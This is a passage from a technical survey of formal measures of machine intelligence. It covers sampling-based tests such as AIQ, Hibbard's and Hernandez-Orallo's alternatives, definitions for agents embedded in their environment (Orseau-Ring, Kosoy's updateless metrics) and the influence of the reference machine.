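Here $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ are the sampled programs, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the total reward the agent collects in one trial with program $p_i$. If one environment has a two-bit program and another a five-bit program, 3,200 draws will include about 800 of the first and 100 of the second.

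Under sampling, every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas $K$ depends only on the shortest. Sampling therefore departs from the definition, but it saves a great deal of computing. An earlier test, the C-test, asks the examinee to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j, and its designers had to work out how complex each series was. According to Legg and Veness, doing this for a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. Sampling avoids that work, but the tester never learns the complexity of any environment in the sample.

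Some sampled programs never finish computing their next output, and others are too slow to use in a test. The tester therefore limits the computation allowed per step and discards any program that exceeds the limit.

The episodes also need a fixed length. A tester cannot know whether a sampled program obeys Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward. Discounting would keep the totals finite, but it gives the least weight to late rewards, which come when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness instead run every trial for the same number of steps and count all rewards equally. The number of steps can still affect which agent scores higher. The agent that explores for 80 steps in the earlier example overtakes its steady rival at step 640, so it scores lower in an episode of 500 steps but higher in one of 1,000.

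### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness named their score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. The symbols are instructions to move along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the current number, read, write, and start or end a loop. Every string of symbols is a valid program, which makes sampling easy. At each step, the program receives the agent's latest action and a record of earlier ones. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation.

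They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance, and discarded programs that lacked a read instruction or a write instruction. They set the limit at 1,000 computation steps per interaction, and about 90% of programs stayed within it.

One extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. Every environment therefore has an equally likely counterpart with the opposite rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. Leike and Hutter describe the same idea for rewards between 0 and 1, where the random agent scores 1/2.

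Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random picks actions at random. Freq ignores observations, tracks the average reward of each action, and usually picks the action with the highest average. Three agents use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation. Q(0) is the simplest of the three, Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

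Each test used 10,000 samples, except those of MC-AIXI, which ran much more slowly. In episodes of 100,000 steps, Random scored 0 and the other agents scored higher, in the ascending order Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes, scores were lower and the simpler agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. More simulations per step raised its score, but letting it learn larger models seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size.

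These were early results with small agents, and their agreement with the expected ranking is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, which they call a single data point. Minor changes to it, such as swapping the order of reward and observation, made no qualitative difference.

Later work has partly confirmed the results. Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* and got similar scores for Freq and the Q-learning agents but different ones for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions also had some effect. He judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, which may mean that the environments are too simple. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence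 of Artificial Systems*, he still considered AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two methods that train neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. With little training, the differences in scores were large, but with enough training, the two methods' best scores were comparable to those of classical Q-learning. The comparable scores fit the suspicion that the test has too few hard environments to separate good agents, though the methods may simply be equally good at such tasks. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) has since added deep Q-learning. *SuperARC*, a different test by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies algorithmic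 information theory to frontier AI models, but it focuses on compression and prediction.

### Hibbard's objections and his alternative

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard raises two objections to the definition itself, which a better approximation would not answer. He objects that easy environments count for more than difficult ones, and that reward counts from the first step, before the agent can have learned anything. He considers both contrary to how we judge people.

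The weights have a finite total, so a finite set of environments must determine almost the entire score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) roughly estimate that the 16 simplest environments could have 95% of the weight. An agent that did badly in the simplest environments would therefore score poorly, even if it excelled in complex ones.

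The problem is milder in Legg and Veness's sample. Almost 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, and by 30 symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. Their filter helps because it removes programs that lack an instruction to read or to write, as very short programs often do.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, replies that the razor applies to answers, whereas the environments in a test are questions, and longer programs make harder questions. But he also shows why a test can't just drop the preference for simplicity. If all environments with the same number of internal states count equally, and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that rewards an action in some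 state, another differs only in the reward it gives there, so agents can't use past experience to predict rewards. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which they can learn from experience.

He objects to counting early reward because a lucky first move in a simple environment can count for more than good play in a hard one. But he concedes that learning quickly is part of intelligence, and counting reward from the first step gives credit for it.

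Hibbard's alternative is a guessing game between two programs. In each round, an evader writes a 0 or a 1 while a predictor, the agent under test, tries to write the same bit. Each then sees what the other wrote. The predictor passes if, after some finite number of rounds, it never guesses wrong again. Its intelligence is the largest $m$ for which it passes against every evader with at most $m$ internal states.

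An evader with a single state can do one of four things: always write 0, always write 1, copy the predictor's last bit, or reverse it. In Hibbard's method, the predictor lists all the possible evaders, predicts the bit that the first one on the list would write, and crosses off any that the record contradicts. Suppose the evader reverses the predictor's last bit, and both sides count as having written 0 before the game begins.

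| Round | Guess | Evader's bit | Evaders still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 (from "always 0") | 1 | always 1, reverse |
| 2 | 1 (from "always 1") | 1 | always 1, reverse |
| 3 | 1 (from "always 1") | 0 | reverse |

Every guess from round 4 on is right, so the two earlier errors don't affect $m$. Hibbard also records $t$, the number of rounds after which the predictor makes no more errors against any evader at that level, so that $(m, t)$ measures learning speed as well.

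The scale has no upper limit, but every agent with finitely many states has a finite score, because a large enough evader can simulate the agent and write the opposite of the bit it predicts. One drawback is that a single failure limits the score. An agent that fails against one two-state evader cannot score above 1, even if it predicts nearly all evaders with a hundred states.

### The anytime test and its restrictions

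Hernández-Orallo and Dowe keep the average over environments but choose the environments more carefully. They want a test that suits people, animals and machines of any speed, and that gives an estimate whenever the tester stops it. To make complexity computable, they define it as a program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps. A 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) similarly suggests a prior that takes computing time into account.

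The test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond, which grows by half after each environment. The complexity level is also multiplied each time by one plus half the agent's average reward. At complexity 10, a reward of 0.6 raises the level to 13 and a reward of −0.2 lowers it to 9. Complexity falls only when the average reward is negative, so an agent that fails on purpose to get back to easy environments lowers its own score. Memorizing an environment doesn't help because none comes up twice.

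At this pace, a test of about 21 minutes covers 50 environments, but each of the first 35 lasts less than a second. A person would score about 0 in those, and the zeros count toward the final average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that speed matters more in short tests and offer a version that counts steps instead of time.

*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes trials of simplified tests of this kind with humans and Q-learning. Legg and Veness mention a related comparison by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the environments, which had at most nine states and simple random patterns, favoured the algorithm.

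The anytime test requires environments to be balanced and reward-sensitive. In a balanced environment, rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random averages 0 in the long run. This excludes worlds that are hostile or generous to random behaviour. An environment is reward-sensitive if, whatever the agent has done so far, it has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps.

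According to *AIXI-style IQ tests*, a forum summary, the test therefore excludes games in which the agent can "die". This is right if dying means that the agent's actions no longer affect its reward. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deliberately allow environments where an agent can go through a wrong door and never be able to return. They reject the stronger requirement that every mistake be reversible because many real environments give no second chance, and because agents that always get one tend to be greedier and less reflective.

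Suppose the first action opens one of two doors, and the agent cannot go back. Every later reward is between −1 and −0.8 behind the left door and between 0.8 and 1 behind the right door, depending on the action. A random agent averages 0, and actions always affect reward, so the environment can meet both conditions. The test can therefore include environments in which an early action determines nearly all of the outcome, although it excludes those in which an early action determines it completely.

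### What practice and resets do to a score

Legg and Veness mention Legg and Hutter's suggestion that agents could train on sample environments before the test. With this training, they expect a very powerful agent like AIXI to score highly on any reference machine. A simpler pair of doors shows what training changes. Behind one door, every step gives a reward of 1. Behind the other, every step gives 0, and the agent can't go back through either door. Each door is equally likely to be the good one, and the agent has no information about which it is.

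| Agent | Average reward in a single attempt | After one practice attempt | Average over ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses at random every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learns from the first attempt | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Knows the right door beforehand | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A practice attempt followed by a reset perfectly distinguishes the learner from the random agent, which a single attempt cannot do. A tester who wants to measure learning ability therefore has a good reason to allow practice. But the learner's score of 1 leaves out the half of cases in which it chose the wrong door in practice and would have stayed there without the reset. Practice also hides the advantage of the agent that knew the right door from the start.

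Hibbard's measure is designed to ignore early errors in $m$. His game also has no traps, which are situations that the agent enters by its own action and from which no later policy can recover the lost value. The evader's next bit never depends on the current guess, so the predictor can always win the next round, whatever mistakes it has made.

In Legg and Veness's test, choosing the wrong door lowers the reward for the rest of the episode, but the agent starts afresh with the next program. The same is true of the anytime test when the environment changes. In an anytime test with 50 environments, choosing the door with rewards near −0.8 instead of the one with rewards near 1 directly lowers the final average by only 1.8/50, or about 0.04. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also recommend letting a random agent run in each environment for a while before the examinee enters, so the irreversible choice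 may already have been made. An agent could therefore score well on these tests by learning quickly from its mistakes, even if its first mistake in a world without resets would lose it nearly all the reward it could have earned.

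## Measuring an agent that is part of the world

A tester can restart an agent after a bad trial because the agent's program sits outside the trial environment, so nothing that happens there can damage it. Legg–Hutter intelligence relies on the same assumption for every environment in its sum. An agent that is outside its environment and connected to it only by actions and percepts is called a Cartesian agent, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter repeat a common comparison between such an agent and a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

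A technician can alter a real machine's hardware, a power cut can shut it down, and a falling object can crush it. Several researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence for an agent that its world can change or destroy.

### What a Cartesian agent leaves out

A Cartesian agent can represent some disasters. Under some hypotheses the rewards drop to zero forever, and under others the percepts stop, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. But the agent cannot represent a change in the rule that chooses its own actions, because its policy is fixed for all histories from the start.

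Suppose a robot will press a button ten times, with a reward of 1 for each press of green and 0 for each press of red. Before it starts, it can earn a bonus of 1 by opening its casing, but if it does, a technician will install a program that always presses red. A Cartesian agent assumes it will make the best choice at every later step, so it expects 1 + 10 = 11 if it opens the casing and 10 if it doesn't, but it will actually get only 1 if it opens the casing.

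A Cartesian hypothesis can mimic the damage, for example by predicting that pressing green stops giving reward once the casing is open. But the agent gets evidence for this only after opening the casing, and by then the program that could have learned from it no longer runs. Opening the casing isn't a trap in the Cartesian model, because a policy of pressing green would still collect all the reward, but the actual agent can no longer follow that policy.

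### Programs that the environment runs

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed what they describe as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. They call the traditional agent immortal and warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or hardware. AIXI cannot predict even a helpful alteration, such as an engineer giving it more efficient code.

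Their first step is to move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At step $t$, the current program $\pi_t$ writes an output $\pi'_t$, which includes a proposal for its own successor. The environment then determines the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that actually runs next. With $h$ for the history so far, the value of the current program is

$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\,\pi'_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t u(h\,\pi'_t\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h\,\pi'_t\,\pi_{t+1})\bigr]$$

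Here $u$ is the utility of the history, $\gamma_t$ is the discount factor and $\rho$ gives the environment's probabilities. The robot may propose to keep its program, but if it opens its casing, $\rho$ assigns probability 1 to the program that always presses red. That program has value 0, so opening the casing is worth only the bonus of 1.

This agent still does its thinking on an external computer with unlimited power. In the second step, Orseau and Ring have the environment perform the agent's computations too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as its surroundings allow. The equation becomes shorter:

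$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

The agent's later choices are now events that $\rho$ predicts. The programmers make the only free choice when they write the initial program $\pi_1$. The most intelligent agent is the $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs of at most some fixed length. Without that limit, the best initial program could be infinitely long.

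Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The designer chooses the starting state of the cells in one square, and the utility is 1 as long as a pattern in that square, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting state is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need machinery that learns about gliders and avoids them. Once the automaton runs, the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

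An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating. Orseau and Ring don't have to solve this problem of self-reference, because they value each candidate program by what happens when the environment runs it and select the best one, however it handles the problem. But an environment that contains the program can respond to the program itself as well as to its actions. For every agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and all other agents a reward of 1. A Cartesian environment cannot treat two programs differently if they always choose the same actions.

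The weak point is $\rho$, which has to contain everything relevant about the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that we have very little insight into it. Wyeth and Hutter think the most extreme version captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who then wrote as Squark, had similarly called the framework too general without some constraint on $\rho$ in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013). A blank prior would not be enough, because the effect of a string of bits depends on the machine that reads it.

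### An innate model of the hardware

Kosoy's constraint is an innate model $N$, a rough description of the agent's hardware or surroundings that the designer builds into the prior. For example, $N$ can describe a universal Turing machine with sensory registers whose contents may change in any way. $N$ then specifies how the agent's computer works but not what the agent will observe. A hypothesis $H$ is a program that computes each state of the universe, including the state of that computer, from the earlier ones.

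In 2013, Kosoy simply updated the Solomonoff prior on $t$ steps of behaviour consistent with $N$, which eliminates every hypothesis that departs from $N$ sooner. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), she replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual penalty:

$$w(H) = 2^{-L(H)}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\bigr)$$

$L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits, $t(H)$ is how long it agrees with $N$, and $t$ is the timescale over which the designer expects $N$ to hold. The second factor can be understood as the probability that an observer who watches for a random time, exponentially distributed with mean $t$, stops watching before $H$ departs from $N$.

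The choice of $t$ can reverse the order of two hypotheses. Suppose one has 10 bits and breaks $N$ at step 1, while the other has 12 bits and never breaks it. The table gives their weights in units of $2^{-12}$.

| Hypothesis | Length alone | $t = 1$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 1{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits, breaks $N$ at step 1 | 4 | 2.53 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 12 bits, never breaks $N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

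At $t = 1$, the shorter hypothesis still leads by about 2.5 to 1. The two are equal at about $t = 3.5$, and by $t = 10$ the longer one leads by about 2.6 to 1. When a hypothesis breaks $N$ long before $t$, the factor is close to $t(H)/t$. At $t = 1{,}000$, breaking $N$ at step 1 therefore penalizes a hypothesis as much as ten extra bits of length.

A hypothesis that breaks $N$ late loses very little weight. At $t = 1{,}000$, a hypothesis in which an anvil crushes the machine at step 5,000 keeps more than 99% of its weight, so the agent can take the anvil seriously while relying on its hardware in the meantime. A designer might also use an innate model to warn an agent of dangers it has not yet experienced.

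Kosoy recommends that $N$ itself allow for the machine's destruction. Otherwise she expects a "weak anvil problem", in which the agent learns that it can be destroyed but has no settled way to describe what happens afterwards. It might conclude, for instance, that its machine has a ghost that behaves at random.

If $t$ is too small, the agent cannot trust its own mind enough to deduce anything. With a larger $t$, it can use what it already knows to learn more. Kosoy conjectured, but did not prove, that this becomes possible at a critical value $t^*$, where intelligence as a function of $t$ would have a kink or a jump.

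A reader objected that a hypothesis like "the states are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on" is extremely short and can be made to agree with $N$ at the first step. Kosoy replied that a large enough $t$ suppresses even the simplest hypotheses of this kind, and that the agent can eliminate others as it gathers data. The reader also worried that if $N$ describes particles with definite positions, quantum mechanics seems to contradict it from the start. Kosoy answered that a hypothesis has to include a translation into the terms of $N$, and that its length covers both the physics and the translation. Quantum mechanics, together with an account of how it produces everyday classical events, would then agree with $N$ for a long time. The sequence of integers would need an enormous table to convert it into observations, so it would no longer be a short hypothesis.

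### Scoring the choice of a program

The weights give a probability distribution over histories of the universe, and the designer supplies a utility function on those histories. Kosoy rejected defining a program's intelligence as the expected utility given that the agent runs that program, because this repeats a fault of evidential decision theory. That theory evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it.

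For example, suppose a rich universe and a poor one are equally likely. Program $r$ gets 0.9 in the rich universe and 0.1 in the poor one. Program $q$ wastes resources and gets 0.05 less in each. But designers in the rich universe install $q$ 90% of the time, and designers in the poor universe install $r$ 90% of the time. Learning that the program is $q$ therefore makes the rich universe nine times as likely as the poor one, and the conditional expectation is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77. For $r$ it is 0.18. Program $q$ scores higher, even though it does worse in both universes, because its presence is evidence that the universe is rich.

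Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, suggests a different definition, in which a "divine intervention" inserts the program at time $t$, whatever happened before. Both universes keep their weight of one half, and $r$ scores 0.5 to $q$'s 0.45. But this definition does badly on Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has examined the agent and filled two boxes before time $t$. The first box contains 0.9 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The second always contains 0.1. An intervention after the boxes are full cannot change their contents, so taking both always appears to yield 0.1 more than taking only the first. Yet agents that take both boxes get 0.1, while agents that take only the first get 0.9.

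| Way of scoring | $q$ | $r$ | Takes one box | Takes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning on the program | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Intervention, first box full half the time | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Updateless | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last row uses updateless decision theory, or UDT, which evaluates a choice from the standpoint of the prior and takes into account everything that logically depends on the choice. Kosoy applies it to the programmer's question of which program to put into the robot. Let $Y(H)$ be the history that hypothesis $H$ computes, and let the function $Q$ read the agent's program from that history. The score of program $q$ is

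$$I(q) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\max}\bigl(U(Y(H)) \,\big|\, Q(Y(H)) = q\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The outer average uses the weights $w(H)$, which are the same for every $q$, so a program does not score higher for being common in rich universes. The inner average is the expected utility in a given universe, assuming its agent runs $q$. In Newcomb's problem, assuming that the agent runs $q$ also determines what the predictor foresaw, and therefore what is in the box.

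Each hypothesis already determines which program its universe contains, so if that program is $r$, assuming $q$ contradicts a mathematical fact. To avoid this, Kosoy uses a method of Benja Fallenstein's that limits how much reasoning may go into the calculation. The method assigns true or false to each mathematical statement by coin toss, and discards every outcome that contains a contradiction shorter than some length $D$. Statements with short proofs are then certain, and others keep an intermediate probability. The subscript "max" means that $D$ is as large as possible without ruling out $q$. The method works if the consequences of running $q$ have a short proof but a proof that the universe contains some other program is long.

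Kosoy could show that this gives the right answer in simple examples, but not in general. One reader suspected that the probabilities don't converge as $D$ grows. Kosoy replied that this doesn't matter as long as the utility function is computable. The metric also has no counterpart to AIXI, meaning no simple description of the agent with the highest score. The agent's computations take time and have side effects in its universe, so the metric evaluates them too.

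### An ideal universe and a physical one

Within weeks, Kosoy found serious faults in this metric. It depends on $t$, and nobody knows which value to choose. It also updates the prior in favour of $N$, although the updateless approach is meant to avoid any updating. As a result, it mishandles bargains with universes in which the agent doesn't exist. Finally, the metric can fail if $N$ is slightly wrong. Suppose $N$ describes the agent as a human brain down to the particles, and the agent discovers that it is really a computer simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. The agent has then found an early violation of $N$, so it has no remaining basis for trusting its own mind.

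Her second metric uses two universes. In the ideal universe $X$, the agent's machine always works exactly as $N$ describes. In the physical universe $Y$, anything may happen to the machine, and only $Y$ counts for utility. The score of a program $q$ is

$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_T\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\bigr] \,\Big|\, N\Bigr]$$

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
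| $T$ | A random program that computes the ideal universe $X(T)$, drawn from the Solomonoff prior but restricted to programs that obey $N$ |
| $Q(X(T)) = q$ | The assumption that the agent's program in the ideal universe is $q$ |
| $D$ | A random program that computes the physical universe $Y(D)$, drawn from the Solomonoff prior without any restriction |
| $U(Y(D))$ | The utility, between 0 and 1, of the physical universe |
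| $\mathbb{E}_L$ | The expected utility under limited logical reasoning, given the assumption about $q$ |

$D$ now stands for a hypothesis about the physical universe, not a proof length. To calculate $\mathbb{E}_L$, one writes the utility as a binary fraction and finds the expected value of each digit. Random bits may spell out a proof that "the agent's program is $q$" implies that the digit is 1, or a proof that it implies 0. The expected digit is the probability of a proof of 1 divided by the probability of a proof of either value. A proof that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely to appear, so it counts that much more. Short proofs need this extra weight because a false assumption implies everything. If the ideal universe actually contains a different program $r$, one can prove that, contradict the assumption, and derive both values of the digit, but such proofs tend to be long.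 A short proof is more likely to rely on a real connection between the program and the utility.

No signal passes between the two universes, so they affect the score jointly only if the same reasoning applies to both. Suppose $T$ is a simple model of a company choosing a program for its robots, and $Y(D)$ contains a real company that chooses in the same way. If we assume that the company in $T$ installs $q$, it follows that the real one does too. Even if the real robots overheat or get crushed, the utility function still evaluates what happens afterwards. A program therefore scores highly if its imperfect copies do well in the physical universe.

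This removes the parameter $t$, because $N$ holds forever in the ideal universe and need not hold at all in the physical one. The physical universe keeps the raw prior and may not contain the agent. A small discrepancy between $N$ and the real hardware no longer destroys the agent's trust in its own mind. Kosoy later used the same separation to design an agent that learns in two stages. The drawback of the second metric is that $N$ no longer describes the universe in which utility is measured. With the first metric, a designer could define utility in terms of the objects in $N$, but the second needs a utility function that assigns a number to every computable universe.

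### Utility in every computable universe

Kosoy took up this problem in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). The title refers to physicist Max Tegmark's "level IV" multiverse, which contains every mathematical structure. Kosoy represents each possible universe by an infinite sequence of bits and weights the sequences by the Solomonoff prior.

Kosoy's example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and wants gliders. Its utility is the number of gliders at each step, with later steps discounted. To extend this utility to all universes, she fixes a one-to-one code $f$ between bit sequences and histories of the grid, including histories that break the rules of the game. The new utility function counts gliders in the cells that obey the rules and subtracts an amount for each cell that breaks them. If someone runs the game on an ordinary computer, a short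 program can extract the cells from a description of our universe, so the agent cares about those gliders too. Kosoy thinks human preferences may have a similar form, with an innate model of people and their emotions in place of the game.

The choice of code seems arbitrary. Replacing $f$ with another code $g$ changes the probabilities by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that translates between the codes. One commenter objected that this factor is large. Even a 10-bit translation would allow a factor of about 1,000. A predictor that starts with an error of this size can correct it from data, but no observation can correct a utility function. The commenter also argued that a suitable code could make the agent respond to almost any observation with a silly action. Kosoy agreed that the code has this influence but said that the choice of reference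 machine has just as much, which doesn't make either choice less arbitrary.

Kosoy requires the utility function to be bounded. Without a bound, the largest utility that programs of $n$ bits can produce may grow faster than any computable function of $n$, while their weights fall only as $2^{-n}$, so the expected utility would almost always be infinite. She also rules out utility functions with certain jumps. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It loses nothing by waiting, so it may put off the press forever, just as the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's example never cashes in. The utility function jumps here because histories with later and later presses all have utility 1, but they approach the history with no press, which has utility 0.

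Her condition forbids such a drop but allows a jump upward, so it is weaker than Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement. For example, a utility function may assign less than 1 to every finite lifetime and 2 to living forever.

An updateless agent cares a good deal about the distant future, even if its designer chose a steep discount. If a program computes some universe, a slightly longer one can compute the same universe and leave out its first million steps, so events in the distant future of the first sequence come at the start of the second. With a discount of 1% per step, an event a million steps away has a direct weight of about $10^{-4365}$. If specifying the new starting point takes 40 extra bits, the same event has a weight of about $10^{-12}$ through the shifted copy.

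The decision theorist Wei Dai questioned whether we ought to care in this way. A date such as a power of ten has a short description, so it counts for much more than an ordinary date nearby, and he saw no reason to value it more. Kosoy answered that places that are easy to specify appear in more simulations, and that without some penalty on remote places, Boltzmann brains (minds that form by chance in a vast universe) would dominate the utility.

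Dai also objected that the prior gives no weight to uncomputable universes. If people found a device that seemed to solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve, the agent could never conclude that the device does so. Kosoy replied that the agent could always suppose that the device relies on a powerful but computable theory. Dai considered the assumption that the universe is computable too uncertain to build into an AI that might be unable to abandon it through reasoning.

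### Trusting a successor

An embedded agent that rewrites itself has to judge whether the new version will act well. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in Orseau and Ring's framework, using a model based on formal logic. They found that naive methods can make an agent put off an important task forever. Another difficulty is the Löbian obstacle. No consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that demands such a proof can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system. Each rewrite would weaken the system further until no more rewrites were possible. Kosoy's metrics also use proofs in a fixed system to evaluate programs, and they face the same obstacle.

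Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism is a partial solution. It adds an unspecified number $\kappa$ to the system, and whenever $\kappa$ is above 0, the agent may trust what the system proves if it replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$ in the conclusion. Each act of trust uses up one unit of $\kappa$, but the agent cannot prove any upper limit on $\kappa$, so it never knows that the units have run out. Kosoy proved that a version of this method allows an endless chain of successors, but said that combining it with her metric raised questions she didn't yet fully understand.

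### When an agent treats its own actions as data

Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct change to AIXI, which they thought other researchers had seriously neglected. AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take the actions as given. Joint AIXI instead applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program generated both, so the agent's own actions become evidence about the world.

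Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, it pulls a certain lever 90% of the time and a pull gives a reward of 1. Under hypothesis B, it pulls the lever 10% of the time and a pull gives no reward. AIXI averages the two and expects a reward of 1/2 from a pull. Joint AIXI updates on the pull itself, which makes A nine times as likely as B, so it expects 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe Joint AIXI's beliefs as a form of evidential decision theory, which Kosoy had rejected for scoring programs.

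Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment in which every percept repeats the preceding action. If the hypothesis "the percept copies the action" has 10 bits, dominance ensures that AIXI's mixture gives the observed percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the history and whatever the actions. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some action sequences, the corresponding probability under joint AIXI falls to zero. These action sequences are uncomputable, so no program generates the whole history and Solomonoff's theorem gives no guarantee, even though half the bits follow an obvious rule.

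The failure depends on the prior's missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the probabilities are rescaled, as Solomonoff preferred, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance. Their negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own and may never produce a sequence on which it fails. Nobody knows whether it would learn to act well in ordinary environments.

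*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Wyeth and Hutter offered joint AIXI to illustrate these failures, not to solve them. It adds that probably no program can approximate joint AIXI's policy from below. The agent's interaction with even a simple environment may then fall outside the class of histories it considers possible.

Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor developed. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that can themselves use the oracle. The agent's own policy is then among the things it can predict, and there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's. A program can also approximate a suitable oracle, giving answers that eventually stop changing. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how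 the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

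## How the choice of reference machine can decide the result

AIXI, Legg–Hutter intelligence and Kosoy's metrics all use weights that depend on a reference machine. Changing the machine adds only a limited amount to a predictor's error, but an agent may act on the wrong weights for as long as it runs.

### Evidence an agent never collects

Suppose a change of machine makes a false hypothesis ten bits shorter. If the true hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and the false one gives each bit an even chance, ten more observations cancel the advantage. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it always gets this evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore say that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences.

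A change of machine has a different effect on the earlier choice between a button that always pays 3/4 and a lever that pays either 1 per pull or nothing. The odds were 2 to 1 that the lever pays. Suppose the change makes the hypothesis that the lever pays nothing ten bits shorter, so the odds that it pays fall to 1 to 512. With $n$ steps left, trying the lever gains $n/4$ if it pays and loses 3/4 if it doesn't, so the agent tries it only if $n$ is above 1,536. An agent with 1,000 steps left presses the button every time. Both hypotheses predict the button's reward of 3/4, so the odds never change, even if the lever would have paid 1 at every step.

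This agent perfectly predicts what it sees. Hutter had proved a similar result for AIXI, that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take. In the lever example, a longer life would solve the problem, because a trial loses the agent at most 3/4 in reward. Leike and Hutter construct one prior under which the agent learns nothing useful from trials, and another under which a trial seems to lose it all future reward.

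### The indifference prior

Their indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. They start from an ordinary machine $U$ and define a new one, $U'$, whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits $s_1, \ldots, s_m$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t})$$

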